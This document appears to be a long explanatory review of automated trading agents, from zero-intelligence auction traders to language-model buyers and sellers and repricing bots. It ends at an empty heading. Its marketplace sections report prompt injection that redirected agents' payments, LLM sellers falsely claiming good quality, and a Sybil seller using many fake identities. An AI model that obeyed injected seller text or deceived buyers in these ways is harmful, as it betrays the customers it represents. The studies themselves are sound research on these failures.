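Gjerstad and Shachat dispute the second premise, that the random traders have no skill. Gode and Sunder described the ban on losing trades as a budget constraint, which the market enforces on everyone. An exchange can reasonably stop a buyer from bidding more money than she has, but the ban in the simulations is much stronger, because it stops her from bidding more than the good is worth to her. In a real exchange, a buyer with $50 can bid all of it for something she values at $10, because the organisers don't know her valuation. Gjerstad and Shachat point out that to enforce the rule, the organisers would have to interrogate buyers, search them and confiscate their spare cash.

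The constraint is therefore part of the trader's behaviour. Economists call it individual rationality, which means never agreeing to a trade that leaves you worse off. The constrained and unconstrained programs traded under the same auction rules, so the difference in their efficiency must come from the constraint.

Knowing what a thing is worth to you and refusing to lose money on it takes very little skill, so none of this shows that intelligence matters a great deal. A weaker version of Gode and Sunder's argument survives, in which the market's rules are enough to produce an efficient outcome once traders refuse losses. Gjerstad and Shachat themselves conclude that individual rationality is both necessary and sufficient for such an outcome.

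### The rule that wiped the book

Whether a budget constraint is enough to make a market of random traders efficient depends on a detail of the software. In Gode and Sunder's auction, every trade cancelled all unaccepted bids and asks, a rule they mentioned as a simplification. In *Allocative efficiency and traders' protection under zero intelligence behavior*, LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2008) tested constrained random traders with and without this rule, in 500 runs each, with 200 traders per run. Average efficiency was 91.0 per cent with the rule and 49.7 per cent without it, and every run with the rule was more efficient than every run without it.

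Wiping the book forces traders to quote again, which gives each of them many random draws. Without it, each trader in these simulations quoted only once per session. A buyer who values the good at $10 and draws a bid of $2 is stuck with that bid until the close. Nearly all of the lost efficiency came from missed trades like hers. LiCalzi and colleagues also found that wiping the book after only some of the trades is enough to keep efficiency high, but that efficiency also depends on the number of traders. With 40 traders, it averaged only 73.5 per cent even when every trade wiped the book.

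Random traders do well when the rules discard everyone's orders after each sale, because they get plenty of fresh chances to quote, but real exchanges do not normally work this way. In *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling*, LiCalzi and Pellizzari report that learning raises efficiency sharply when orders stay in the book after a trade and slightly lowers it when each trade clears the book. How much the trader matters therefore depends on how easily the rules let traders recover from a bad quote.

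### Bidding programs against people

By the end of the 1990s, several programs did better than random. The two main ones were Cliff's ZIP ("zero-intelligence plus") and the Gjerstad–Dickhaut program. ZIP adds a profit margin to its reservation price and adjusts the margin in response to the market. A seller with a cost of $2.00 and a margin of 10 per cent asks $2.20, and lowers the margin if others are trading for less.

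At IBM, Das, Hanson and colleagues (2001), in *Agent-human interactions in the continuous double auction*, put versions of both into the same auction as human traders. The programs consistently made significantly larger gains than the people did. This surprised the researchers, because all-human and all-program markets had each come close to perfect efficiency. But efficiency measures the traders' total gain, not how it is divided, and a trader who buys at a lower price gains at the seller's expense without changing the total. Trades in the mixed markets also kept occurring far from the equilibrium price, which had not happened when people or programs traded only among themselves.

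Later work suggests that the programs' advantage depended heavily on speed and the laboratory set-up. In experiments reported in the Foresight review, traders received their orders gradually, as in a real market, instead of all at once, and the programs no longer clearly beat the people. The choice of program also matters. *Agent-Human Interactions in the Continuous Double Auction, Redux* repeated IBM's contest between people and ZIP, and found that GDX, a descendant of the Gjerstad–Dickhaut program, did significantly better than ZIP against human opponents.

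A strategy can also win money and contribute nothing to the market. In 1990 the Santa Fe Institute began a series of tournaments for trading programs. Miller, Palmer and Rust report that markets with a mix of entries typically converged to equilibrium and were nearly 100 per cent efficient, and that a simple rule of thumb outperformed more complex algorithms. The winner, by Todd Kaplan, is now known as the Sniper. It waits while other programs exchange bids and offers, then takes the best price available once the spread is small, the price is unusually good or time is running out. This works well as long as other programs keep making offers, but in a market made up entirely of Snipers, nothing happens until just before the close because they all wait.

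### Language models in Smith's market

In September 2026, Struski and colleagues put language-model agents into a copy of Smith's first market, with 11 buyers and 11 sellers. Reservation prices on each side ran from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents. The equilibrium was again six trades at $2.00. The largest possible total gain was $7.50 a round. Pairing the buyer with the highest reservation price and the seller with the lowest contributes $2.50 of this, and the sixth such pair, both at $2.00, contributes nothing.

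Each run had five rounds of up to 300 turns. On every turn, the software randomly picked an agent that had not yet traded and asked whether it wanted to post a price. A bid had to be higher than the highest standing bid, and an ask had to be lower than the lowest standing ask. If the new price met the other side's best price, the trade went through at once at the price already on the book. The prompt gave the agent its reservation price, the best bid and ask, the market history and its own past actions. It also told the agent to maximise profit and forbade it to trade at a loss. The exchange would have accepted a losing offer, so the constraint was part of the trader, as Gjerstad and Shachat say it should be.

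Struski and colleagues ran the market ten times with each of three models, which newer models have since replaced. Within each run, all 22 agents used the same model.

| Traders | Efficiency in rounds 1 to 5 (%) | Average trades per round | α, round 1 | α, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79, 86, 89, 89, 91 | 5.8 | 27.6 | 11.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83, 70, 66, 58, 72 | 4.3 | 24.7 | 28.1 |
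| GPT-5.4 | 47, 59, 56, 36, 67 | 3.0 | 20.1 | 15.6 |
| Smith's human traders | not given | 5.6 | 11.8 | 3.5 |

None of the three models matched the human traders on α in any round, and only GPT-5.4 mini improved steadily, as the humans did. The human row comes from a single session, but it is a fair benchmark because many later experiments with people have converged in the same way. GPT-5.4's average price stayed between $1.82 and $2.13 while the market realised as little as 36 per cent of the possible gains from trade. Cliff's argument implies that in a symmetrical market, an average price near equilibrium is weak evidence that the market is working.

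#### One cent at a time

Most of the agents' offers improved on the standing price by exactly one cent. If the best bid is $1.50 and the best ask is $2.50, it takes 100 such offers to close the gap, which is a third of the round. An agent could trade at any point by accepting the other side's price, and the models differed in when they did so. Gemini agents accepted when the gap was about 50 cents on average. GPT-5.4 agents nearly always waited until the gap was close to zero, and rounds often ended before that happened.

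An agent can be tempted to wait for a better price. Suppose a buyer values the good at $2.75, the best bid is $1.90 and the best ask is $2.00. She can accept the ask and gain 75 cents for certain, or bid $1.91 and gain 84 cents if a seller accepts. If a failed bid means no trade, bidding is worth the risk only when the chance of success is above about 89 per cent. But while time remains, she may reasonably expect another turn. When everyone reasons like this, each agent relies on someone else to close the gap between bid and ask, much as in a market full of Snipers.

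GPT-5.4 lost gains partly because it made too few trades and partly because traders with less to gain often made them. It averaged three trades a round and realised 53 per cent of the possible gains, whereas the best-placed buyers and sellers could have realised 80 per cent with three trades. Deals going to traders with less to gain were also the main source of loss for GPT-5.4 mini, which completed nearly as many trades as in equilibrium but still fell short of full efficiency.

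Constrained random traders avoid the stalemate because they do not hold out for the extra 9 cents. A random buyer with the same value of $2.75 draws a bid between zero and $2.75, so each bid has a 27 per cent chance of meeting the $2.00 ask. If the ask stayed at $2.00, the buyer would have a 96 per cent chance of a deal within ten turns, and would still pay only $2.00. LiCalzi and colleagues showed that random traders lose efficiency when they get a single draw, but in this auction the average agent gets about 14 turns a round. The language models also had many turns, but used most of them to move the price by a cent.

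This comparison is an inference, since Struski and colleagues did not run random traders in their auction. Doing so would take little compute and would show directly how much the agents' caution reduces efficiency.

#### Why the smallest model did best

GPT-5.4 mini was the smallest and least capable of the three models, but its markets were the most efficient and the most like human ones, probably because its buyers were less patient. Nearly 40 per cent of the buyers' improvements to the best bid were larger than 25 cents, whereas over 90 per cent of the sellers' improvements were the minimum one cent. The buyers' larger steps closed the spread in time. Buyers and sellers had mirror-image positions and almost identical prompts, so the difference between them comes from the model, not the market.

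The result shows that a more capable model does not always produce a more efficient market. It is not enough to conclude that bigger models make worse traders, because the three models come from two companies and Struski and colleagues say that they did not design the experiment to test the effect of size.

#### Would more time have helped?

The 300-turn limit may have caused the failure. Smith's trading days could end when nobody wanted to trade, while the software cut the agents off as they were still haggling. Struski and colleagues concede that a longer round might have produced more trades, but reply that slowness is itself a form of inefficiency, because a market is less efficient until it settles.

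That reply is only partly convincing, because the 300-turn limit is arbitrary. The instructions also mentioned a cap on orders without giving the number. An agent could have worked it out from the numbered turns in the history, but only after the first round, so during that round it could not tell when to hurry, whereas people in a laboratory can watch a clock. A better test would state the limit in the prompt and run the market with 300, 1,000 and 3,000 turns.

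The limit can't explain everything, though. People get better at this market with practice, but the efficiency of Gemini's agents fell from 83 per cent in the first round to 58 per cent in the fourth, even though they were willing to cross a wide spread and the limit was the same each time. Their prices were also more scattered in the last round than in the first.

Struski and colleagues report that Jingru Jia and Zehua Yuan repeated Smith's experiment with language models in 2024 and found no convergence to equilibrium. Jia and Yuan's exchange used different rules. It recorded the prices that agents posted and matched any bid and ask that crossed, without requiring each new quote to improve on the last. Since agents failed to converge fully under both sets of rules, the order book that Struski and colleagues used is probably not the only cause. Their newer study is the stronger evidence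 because it covers several models and averages over repeated runs. Incomplete convergence also complicates the detection of collusion, since a price above the competitive level may only mean that the agents have not converged.

Changing the rules might still help. If the exchange required every new quote to improve on the last by at least 25 cents, a one-dollar gap would close in four offers instead of a hundred. Some traders could no longer fine-tune their prices, and the best step size would depend on the agents. Struski and colleagues kept the rules the same for all three models, so their results cannot show how much of the lost efficiency a different auction would recover.

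## Search, bargaining and trust in open marketplaces

In a continuous double auction, the exchange matches buyers and sellers of identical goods. Someone selling a used bicycle has to find interested buyers herself, agree on a price with one of them and convince that person that the brakes work. The buyer has to decide how long to keep looking and how much of the description to believe.

### The market for lemons

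Information is asymmetric when one side of a trade knows something relevant that the other side cannot check beforehand. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof showed how this can ruin a market even when every possible trade would benefit both sides. His main example was used cars, where "lemon" means a bad car.

Suppose a good car is worth $8,000 to its owner and $10,000 to a buyer, while a lemon is worth $2,000 to its owner and $3,000 to a buyer. Half the cars are good. If buyers could tell them apart, every car would sell. Since they can't, a buyer will pay at most the average value, which is $6,500. Owners of good cars refuse that price and withdraw. Buyers can work out that any car still for sale is a lemon, so they offer no more than $3,000. Only the lemons sell, and the $2,000 gain from trading each good car is lost.

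Whether the market collapses depends on the share of cars that are good. If that share is *g*, a buyer will pay up to 10,000*g* + 3,000(1 − *g*). This reaches the $8,000 that owners of good cars want when *g* is 5/7, or about 71 per cent, so the market collapses only if the share is lower. In that case, owners of good cars need some way to prove what they have, such as a guarantee that would be too expensive for the owner of a lemon to offer.

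### Kasbah's haggling programs

Early software agents avoided most of this problem because they dealt in simple goods and exchanged little except prices. In Chavez and Maes's *Kasbah* (1996), a user gave her selling agent the price she hoped for, the lowest price she would accept and a deadline. The agent started at the hoped-for price and moved towards the lowest as the deadline approached. Buying agents did the reverse. On its turn, an agent offered its current price to one trader on the other side.

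In one test, an agent selling the ace of spades started at 100 and could lower its price to 50 over just under four minutes. A buying agent started at 70 and could raise its offer to 110 over a slightly longer period. After 77 seconds, the seller was asking 83 and the buyer was offering 81. Nineteen seconds later, the seller offered the card at 79 and the buyer accepted. The software chose the order of turns at random, and if the buyer had made an offer first, the seller would have got about 83.

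People who tried Kasbah were disappointed when their agents did things no person would do, such as taking an offer when a better one was available. This happened because an agent accepted the first offer that met its current price. A revised version let agents check who in the marketplace currently had the best price. Chavez, Dreilinger and colleagues report in *A Real-Life Experiment in Creating an Agent Marketplace* that 171 visitors to a symposium in October 1996 used the revised version for six hours to trade cameras, mugs and other small goods for play money. The visitors created 625 agents, 510 of which made deals.

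Users could also choose how quickly an agent made concessions. "Anxious" buying agents paid about 45 units for a mug on average, and "frugal" ones about 25. Oddly, for most goods the frugal agents also completed a larger share of their purchases. But users changed or deleted their agents 6.5 times each on average, so the figures partly reflect haggling by people. When a visitor spread a false rumour that everyone would get a free watch, people rushed to change their agents' limits, which made the price of watches plunge.

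The trial hardly tested trust, because when one party to a deal failed to turn up, a desk with spare goods and money completed it. Chavez and colleagues planned a longer trial without the desk and were designing a way for its users to report untrustworthy traders.

### The Trading Agent Competition

From 2000, research groups entered programs in an annual contest that required buying several things that are useless on their own. *The 2001 Trading Agent Competition* (Wellman, Greenwald and colleagues, 2002) describes the second contest. Eight programs acted as travel agents with eight clients each, and had 12 minutes to assemble trips from 28 simultaneous auctions for flights, hotel rooms and entertainment tickets. A flight without a hotel room earned nothing, and a complete trip earned 1,000 points plus bonuses, minus 100 for each day by which it missed the client's preferred dates.

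In the first contest, the organisers tried to discourage last-minute bidding by closing a hotel auction early if nobody bid for a while. The programs got round this rule by placing the smallest permitted bids at regular intervals, which kept the auctions open, and prices then rose sharply near the end. In 2001 the organisers instead closed one randomly chosen hotel auction each minute from the fourth minute on, so programs had to bid seriously from early in the game.

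The 2001 winner, livingagents, assumed that hotels would cost what they had in earlier rounds. It bought its flights at once, bid high for the rooms it needed and did not monitor the hotel auctions after that. Over 24 games it averaged 3,670 points, against 3,622 for ATTac, which kept revising its price forecasts. ATTac would have come first if the scores had been adjusted for the clients each program happened to draw. Wellman and colleagues explain that livingagents benefited from its rivals, which kept prices down by avoiding rooms that were getting expensive. If all eight programs had used its strategy, their high bids would have driven up room prices and made most trips unprofitable.

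Preparation improved the market as a whole. In the 2002 contest, the programs achieved 67 per cent of the greatest possible value in the qualifying round and 89 per cent in the finals, according to Wellman, Cheng and colleagues (2003) in *Trading Agents Competing*. Giving every program an equal share of the rooms and tickets would have achieved 95 per cent, because the clients' wishes all came from the same distribution, which left little to gain from trading rooms. An equal split also removes the risk of paying for flights and then failing to get a room.

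### Magentic Marketplace

A language-model agent can ask a restaurant whether it has parking, which no Kasbah agent could do. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft, with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, to find out what such conversations achieve. Each customer has an assistant agent and each business a service agent. The assistant searches a directory, exchanges messages with businesses, receives priced proposals and pays for one.

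A customer in the restaurant version wants one to three dishes and one or two amenities. A purchase that meets every requirement is worth twice the average price of the dishes, and any other purchase is worth nothing. Suppose a customer wants live music and a dish that costs $11 on average. She gains $12 if she pays $10 at a restaurant with live music, but loses $9 if she pays $9 at one without it. Total welfare is the sum of these gains and losses over all customers, and it is highest when each customer buys from the cheapest business that meets all her requirements.

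When the software gave each assistant the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the optimum. Welfare was lower when assistants had to write their own search queries, so most of the loss for those two models came from search. Even then, the commercial models did better than a shopper who knew every menu and price but nothing about amenities.

Customers fared worse when their assistants saw 100 results instead of three. Their welfare fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, by 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and by 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. A careful shopper could ignore the extra results and lose nothing. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but contacting more businesses did not lead to better purchases.

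#### The first offer wins

Bansal and colleagues think this is partly because agents strongly favour whichever proposal arrives first. Agents accepted the first proposal between 60 and 100 per cent of the time and hardly ever accepted the third. The researchers put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times, although the smallest gap, with GPT-4.1 hiring contractors, was 60 per cent against 13, or about 4.5 times.

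Taking the first of several equally good offers does not harm the customer, so these percentages alone do not measure harm. Harm occurs when the first offer is poor, which becomes more likely as an assistant contacts more unsuitable businesses. The habit also makes agents' choices hard to interpret. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of what booking agents prefer, requires a model to avoid this habit before it assesses the model's preferences, because the choices of an agent that takes whatever comes first do not show how it weighs price against quality.

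#### Fake awards and hidden orders

In another experiment, the researchers gave some businesses dishonest descriptions. These included fake awards and reviews, warnings about food poisoning at rival restaurants, and prompt injection, which is text disguised as an instruction to the model that reads it. One injection was an instruction for customers' agents to always choose a particular restaurant.

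Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by the manipulation. Gemini 2.5 Flash was mostly unaffected, but under the strongest prompt injection the dishonest restaurant received an average of 1.6 out of 3 possible payments. Prompt injection often redirected every payment made by GPT-4o and two small open models. The two small models also paid a business more often when it claimed awards or popularity.

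### Project Deal

The customers in Magentic Marketplace are invented, so researchers can't ask them whether they were satisfied. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which real people traded their own belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each got a budget of $100. Their agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting the employees. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one for a snowboard identical to the one the buyer already had. The employees then met to exchange the goods.

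Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people, although only one run counted. In two of the runs, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest at the time. Opus agents each closed about two more deals than Haiku agents. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. The same seller sold the same buyer a broken folding bicycle for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

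Sellers who gave instructions to haggle hard got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After adjusting for the higher asking prices, Anthropic found that the instructions had no significant effect.

The people represented by Haiku seem not to have noticed their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus result higher and 11 the Haiku result, without knowing which model had produced which. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time, so this is weak evidence either way. A difference of two or three dollars an item is easy to miss when the two bundles contain different things.

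As with the IBM bidding programs, the better prices are evidence only that stronger agents take a larger share. The extra deals suggest that stronger agents might also create more value. The market was also friendly, with colleagues meeting face to face to hand over the goods.

### False claims when only ratings punish them

Sellers have more opportunity to lie when buyers cannot inspect the goods before paying. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a simulation called TruthMarketTwin. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. Unlike the car owners in Akerlof's example, the sellers chose the quality of what they sold, and the platform set the price according to the quality they claimed.

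| Seller makes | Seller claims | Price | Seller gains | Buyer gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | $8 | $4 | $4 |
| Poor | Poor | $3 | $1 | $1 |
| Poor | Good | $8 | $6 | −$4 |

If buyers expected every claim of good quality to be false, they would refuse anything sold with that claim. Only honestly described poor goods would then sell, as in the lemons outcome, for a joint gain of $2 each instead of $8.

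When ratings were the only check on sellers in Lei and colleagues' simulated market, about 46 of the 357 sales in an average run were poor goods sold as good. Lei and colleagues conclude that the agents autonomously exploit the weaknesses of ratings. When questioned before they acted, all the sellers showed an intention to cheat near the end. But the sellers' prompt made profit their sole objective and allowed them to advertise any quality they liked. Buyers also had more than enough money to buy all the goods, so every item sold whatever the seller's rating, and lying was always the most profitable choice. A seller that only maximised profit would therefore have lied about every unit, but these sellers lied in about 13 per cent of sales.

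The sellers' honesty also gave buyers good reason to keep buying. A buyer who trusts a claim of good quality gains $4 if it is true and loses $4 if it is false, so buyers profit on average as long as fewer than half of such claims are false. In these runs, at most about a quarter were false.

In a second version, sellers could attach a warrant to a claim of good quality by depositing $8. A buyer who suspected a lie could pay $1 to challenge the claim and would receive the deposit if it was false. A successful challenge turned the seller's $6 gain into a $2 loss. False sales fell to 14 out of 462, and total gains rose for both buyers and sellers.

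The incentives cannot fully explain this apparent success of enforcement, because warrants were optional and goods without them also sold out. A seller could have skipped the warrant and lied as profitably as before. GPT-4o must have responded to something else about the version with warrants, and another model might not. The improvement was also fragile. When the researchers gave the sellers messages about a price war, there were 8 false sales per run with warrants and about 10 without.

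### One seller, many names

Ratings work only if a cheat has to keep the same name. In a Sybil attack, one person operates many identities that look independent. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) tested such an attack in the Lemon Market, a simulated used-car market with 12 sellers, 12 buyers and 50 rounds. One deceiver controlled three, six or nine of the seller identities. It sold only poor cars, worth $5,000 each, and advertised them as better ones in a variety of writing styles. A buyer who paid $45,000 for a car advertised as mint would lose $40,000.

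A seller's reputation was the share of its last ten votes that were favourable. When the reputation of one of the deceiver's identities fell below 0.3, the deceiver abandoned that identity and opened a new one, which started at 0.8.

With three false identities, the deceiver took less than 5 per cent of the market's revenue. With nine, it took between 10 and 17 per cent, depending on which model the buyers used. Those nine made up three-quarters of all sellers, so buyers were avoiding most of the fraud. But purchases fell from about ten a round to six. Karten and colleagues attribute this to buyers turning down suspicious listings, though a shortage of honestly listed cars may have contributed, since there were only three honest sellers instead of nine.

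Buyers did not systematically use sellers' reputations, even though honest sellers' scores stayed nearly perfect while those of the false identities fell to between 0.4 and 0.5. When there were six false identities, instructing buyers to check each listing's price and reputation against its description cut the deceiver's share by about 30 per cent and moved buyers from heavy losses to nearly breaking even.

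The researchers assigned the deceiver its role, so the experiment tests the buyers' judgement and cannot show whether language models would commit this fraud unprompted. The researchers also chose the generous starting score of 0.8. A lower score would make a new name less useful to a cheat, but it would also hold back honest newcomers.

### Which failures are new

The lemons problem and the problem of easily changed identities would remain if the language models in these markets were replaced by programs that read only numbers, such as prices and ratings. Such a program couldn't inspect a car either, and a cheat could still change its name. Language models make both problems easier to create, since one model can write convincing advertisements for nine sellers. They may also produce false claims without any plan to cheat. In the market studied in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*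 (2026), the selling agent sees only some of a product's features, may invent others, and attracts buyers by listing more.

Prompt injection would disappear if agents could receive offers but not instructions from each other. A Kasbah agent, for example, could receive an offer of 79 but not an order to ignore all other offers. A language model reads the offer, the advertising and its owner's instructions as text in the same prompt, so it can treat a seller's words as a command.

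Advertising that only makes a product look good is harder to classify, because it works on people too. The leading models in Magentic Marketplace mostly resisted it. However, *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) found that signs of authority, such as a prestigious affiliation, reduced the accuracy of recommendations by as much as 32.5 per cent with the newer Gemini 3 Pro. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measures each marketing cue by the price premium it can offset, and finds that shopping agents respond to some cues and not others, in a pattern that does not exactly match the human one, so a firm cannot assume that safeguards designed for human shoppers will protect its agents.

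Evidence is mixed on whether the order of a list affects what agents choose. The leading models in Magentic Marketplace chose about evenly among three identical businesses. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) cites a benchmark, ACES, in which shopping agents picked products from the top half of the display 77 per cent of the time. A list of three may be too short to show the effect.

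Kasbah's agents took the first acceptable offer because their programmers wrote that rule. The same failure later appeared in Magentic Marketplace, whose assistants had been told to find the lowest price that met every requirement. The remedy could be similar. Kasbah's second version looked up the best current price, and a marketplace for language-model agents could hold all proposals for a fixed time, then deliver them together in random order. Businesses would no longer gain by answering fastest, but an agent might still pick whichever proposal was listed first. In that case, the rule would be fairer to sellers but would not get the customer a better deal.

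## Price wars and price cycles among pricing programs

Shopping programs that compare every seller within seconds give sellers a reason to keep changing their prices and to automate the changes. When several pricing programs respond to one another, prices can cycle. Sellers undercut each other in small steps until one jumps back to a high price, the others follow, and the undercutting starts again.

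In a one-off price war, prices fall until sellers stop cutting them or go out of business. Random volatility can cover the same range of prices as a cycle, but past prices don't help predict the next price. Shuffling the recorded prices distinguishes the two, because it destroys a cycle but leaves random draws statistically unchanged.

### The cycle in the shopbot model

In Greenwald and Kephart's 1999 model, all sellers offer the same good. Some buyers pick a seller at random and pay whatever it charges, up to what the good is worth to them. The rest use a shopbot, a program that looks up every price, and buy from the cheapest seller. Each seller reconsiders its price from time to time. A myopic seller, which follows the "myoptimal" rule, picks the price that would earn the most if no other seller ever responded.

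Suppose five sellers offer a good that costs 0.5 to make and is worth 1 to every buyer. A quarter of buyers choose a seller at random, and the rest compare prices and buy from the cheapest. Each seller gets 5 per cent of the market from the random buyers, and the cheapest also gets the other 75 per cent, for a total of 80 per cent. A seller's profit is its market share times its price minus 0.5. If the smallest possible price cut is 0.002, a seller faces these choices as prices fall.

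| Lowest price among the others | Profit from undercutting it by 0.002 | Profit from charging 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.000 (everyone charges 1) | 0.3984 | 0.1000 |
| 0.750 | 0.1984 | 0.0250 |
| 0.600 | 0.0784 | 0.0250 |
| 0.534 | 0.0256 | 0.0250 |
| 0.532 | 0.0240 | 0.0250 |

Undercutting is profitable for more than 200 steps in a row. Once the lowest price reaches 0.532, the next seller earns more by giving up on the shopbot users and charging 1 to the few buyers who choose it at random. The other sellers follow for the same reason, until only the cheapest seller still has a low price. That seller can then raise its price to 0.998 and still be the cheapest, which increases its profit from 0.0256 to 0.3984. Another seller then charges 0.996, which restarts the cycle.

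The turning point is the price *p* at which 0.80 × (*p* − 0.5) equals 0.025, or 0.53125, the same figure that Greenwald and Kephart derive. Kephart and Greenwald (2001), in *Shopbot Economics*, give a formula that covers buyers who compare any number of prices. Put in words, the turning point is

cost + (value − cost) × (share of buyers who check only one price) ÷ (average number of prices that buyers check).

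Here the share is 0.25 and the average is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 5 = 4, which again gives 0.53125. If every buyer compares at least two prices, the share is zero and the turning point equals the cost. A seller that jumped to a high price would then have no customers, so prices would fall to cost and stay there.

The cycle also depends on sellers being able to make very small cuts. Suppose there are two sellers instead of five, and they can charge only 0.5, 0.625, 0.75, 0.875 or 1. If both charge 0.75, each has half the market and earns 0.125. A seller that cut to 0.625 would win 87.5 per cent of the market but earn only 0.109, so neither cuts and prices stay at 0.75. Greenwald and Kephart show that with ten or more evenly spaced prices, these two sellers have no such resting point. A large enough minimum step can therefore stop a price war, though at a price well above cost.

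### What other pricing rules do

Greenwald and Kephart simulated the five-seller market with 1,000 buyers for 100 million time steps. The myopic sellers soon fell into the cycle, whatever their starting prices. Each earned 0.0515 on average, close to the 0.0531 that the theory predicts. Sellers that drew their prices at random from the one-round equilibrium distribution earned only 0.0255.

These profits imply that buyers paid about 0.76 on average during the endless price war and 0.63 in equilibrium. Sellers therefore did better in the war. Prices in the war fell at a steady rate, so they were near the top of the range as often as near the bottom.

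Derivative followers, which keep moving their price in one direction until profit falls and then reverse, did better still. They earned 0.0841 each, out of a possible 0.10 if all five had charged 1. Greenwald and Kephart's explanation is that a sustained fall in prices requires cuts of the right size at the right time. A seller that cuts its price but stays above the cheapest rival gains no customers and loses margin, so it raises the price again. They call the result tacit collusion, but the term fits loosely, because a derivative follower does not respond to its rivals' prices and so cannot deter or punish a rival that undercuts it.

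Kephart and colleagues tested how well such a group withstands an outsider. They used a slightly different market, with no production cost and a wider range of buyers, and let one seller follow a different rule from the other four. The table gives the lone seller's profit as a percentage of what each seller would earn in a cartel.

| Lone seller's rule | Against four equilibrium sellers | Against four myopic sellers | Against four derivative followers |
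|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 26 | 24 | 107 |
| Myopic | 37 | 67 | 138 |
| Derivative follower | 27 | 27 | 77 |

Five derivative followers earn 77 each. If one switches to the myopic rule, it earns 138 and the other four drop to 45. The myopic rule is the best of the three against each group, but when all five sellers adopt it, they earn 67 each, less than the 77 they earned as derivative followers. Kephart and colleagues compare this to the Prisoner's Dilemma. They also caution that a myopic seller needs to know exactly how buyers behave, which a real shop seldom does, so a derivative follower may be the only practical choice.

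A seller can also gain at its rivals' expense by repricing faster. In the original market, a myopic seller that repriced five times as often as its four rivals earned 0.111, while they earned 0.035 each. Greenwald and Kephart expected an arms race in which sellers would flood the shopbots with price requests until the shopbots began to charge for answers.

Learning from experience does not reliably end the cycle. Greenwald and Kephart tried two "no-regret" procedures, which shift towards prices that would have earned more in the past. With two sellers, one procedure cycled and the other settled on the random equilibrium. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) reports that Q-learners with no record of past prices also take turns undercutting each other and then raise their prices again.

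Buyers do not always benefit during a price war. Kephart and colleagues modelled brokers that chose which categories of news to sell and what to charge. When one category was more popular than the rest, the brokers dropped the others to compete for it, and customers who wanted the other categories could no longer buy them.

### Sellers that look ahead

A myopic seller assumes its rivals will not respond, but in this market they always do. *Foresight-based pricing algorithms in an economy of software agents* (1998) reports that even the smallest amount of lookahead could greatly reduce or eliminate price wars.

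Kephart and colleagues show how this works with two sellers, one myopic and one a Q-learner that gives some weight to future profit. Production is free, and a monopolist would charge 0.5. At high prices the learner undercuts just as a myopic seller would. But once the rival's price has fallen to about 0.196, the learner cuts its own straight to 0.037. The rival can no longer gain by undercutting, so it raises its price to 0.5, and the learner then prices just below that. By giving up some profit for one turn, the learner skips the least profitable part of the price war. Its average profit was 0.1089, compared with 0.0892 for each of two myopic sellers, and its myopic rival gained almost as much.

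When both sellers were learners, one of them ended each price war so early that prices never fell below 0.44. The sellers earned 0.1254 and 0.1171, together 97 per cent of what a monopolist would make. Kephart and Tesauro (2000), in *Pseudo-Convergent Q-Learning by Competitive Pricebots*, found that such pairs settle only approximately, on two different pricing policies. Foresight shortens price wars, which hurts buyers because it removes the low-price part of the cycle.

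### Repricing on Amazon

In 2011, two real programs drove up the price of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook on developmental biology. Two Amazon sellers each listed a new copy for more than a million dollars, while used copies started at $35.54. The biologist Michael Eisen followed the listings for over a week, and the AI Incident Database has a copy of his account, *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011).

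Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. The product of the two numbers is about 1.268, so both prices rose by nearly 27 per cent a day. At that rate, a price of $135 takes about seven weeks to reach the peak of $23,698,655.93. The day after the peak, profnath's price was $106.23, presumably because someone had noticed, and bordeebook's then fell to $134.97.

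Only profnath was undercutting. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own the book and meant to buy profnath's copy if an order came in, so it needed a margin. Neither rule depended on profit or on what a buyer would pay. Two such rules send prices up without limit if the product of their multipliers is above 1, and down towards zero if it is below 1. They cannot produce a cycle, because neither rule ever reverses the direction of prices. A maximum price in either program would have stopped the climb.

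Amazon sellers also produce true price cycles. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* studies a large dataset on sellers there who use repricing software. When a seller turned the software on, it cut its price by about 17 per cent, and market prices fell by about 10 per cent. To escape the resulting price wars, software companies added "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a seller's price to try to get rivals to follow. In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, rivals did follow, and prices eventually rose by 11.4 per cent. Programmers wrote these increases into the software, whereas in Greenwald and Kephart's model they result from each seller's own profit calculation. Cycles are still fairly rare in the Amazon data.

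### The Crash

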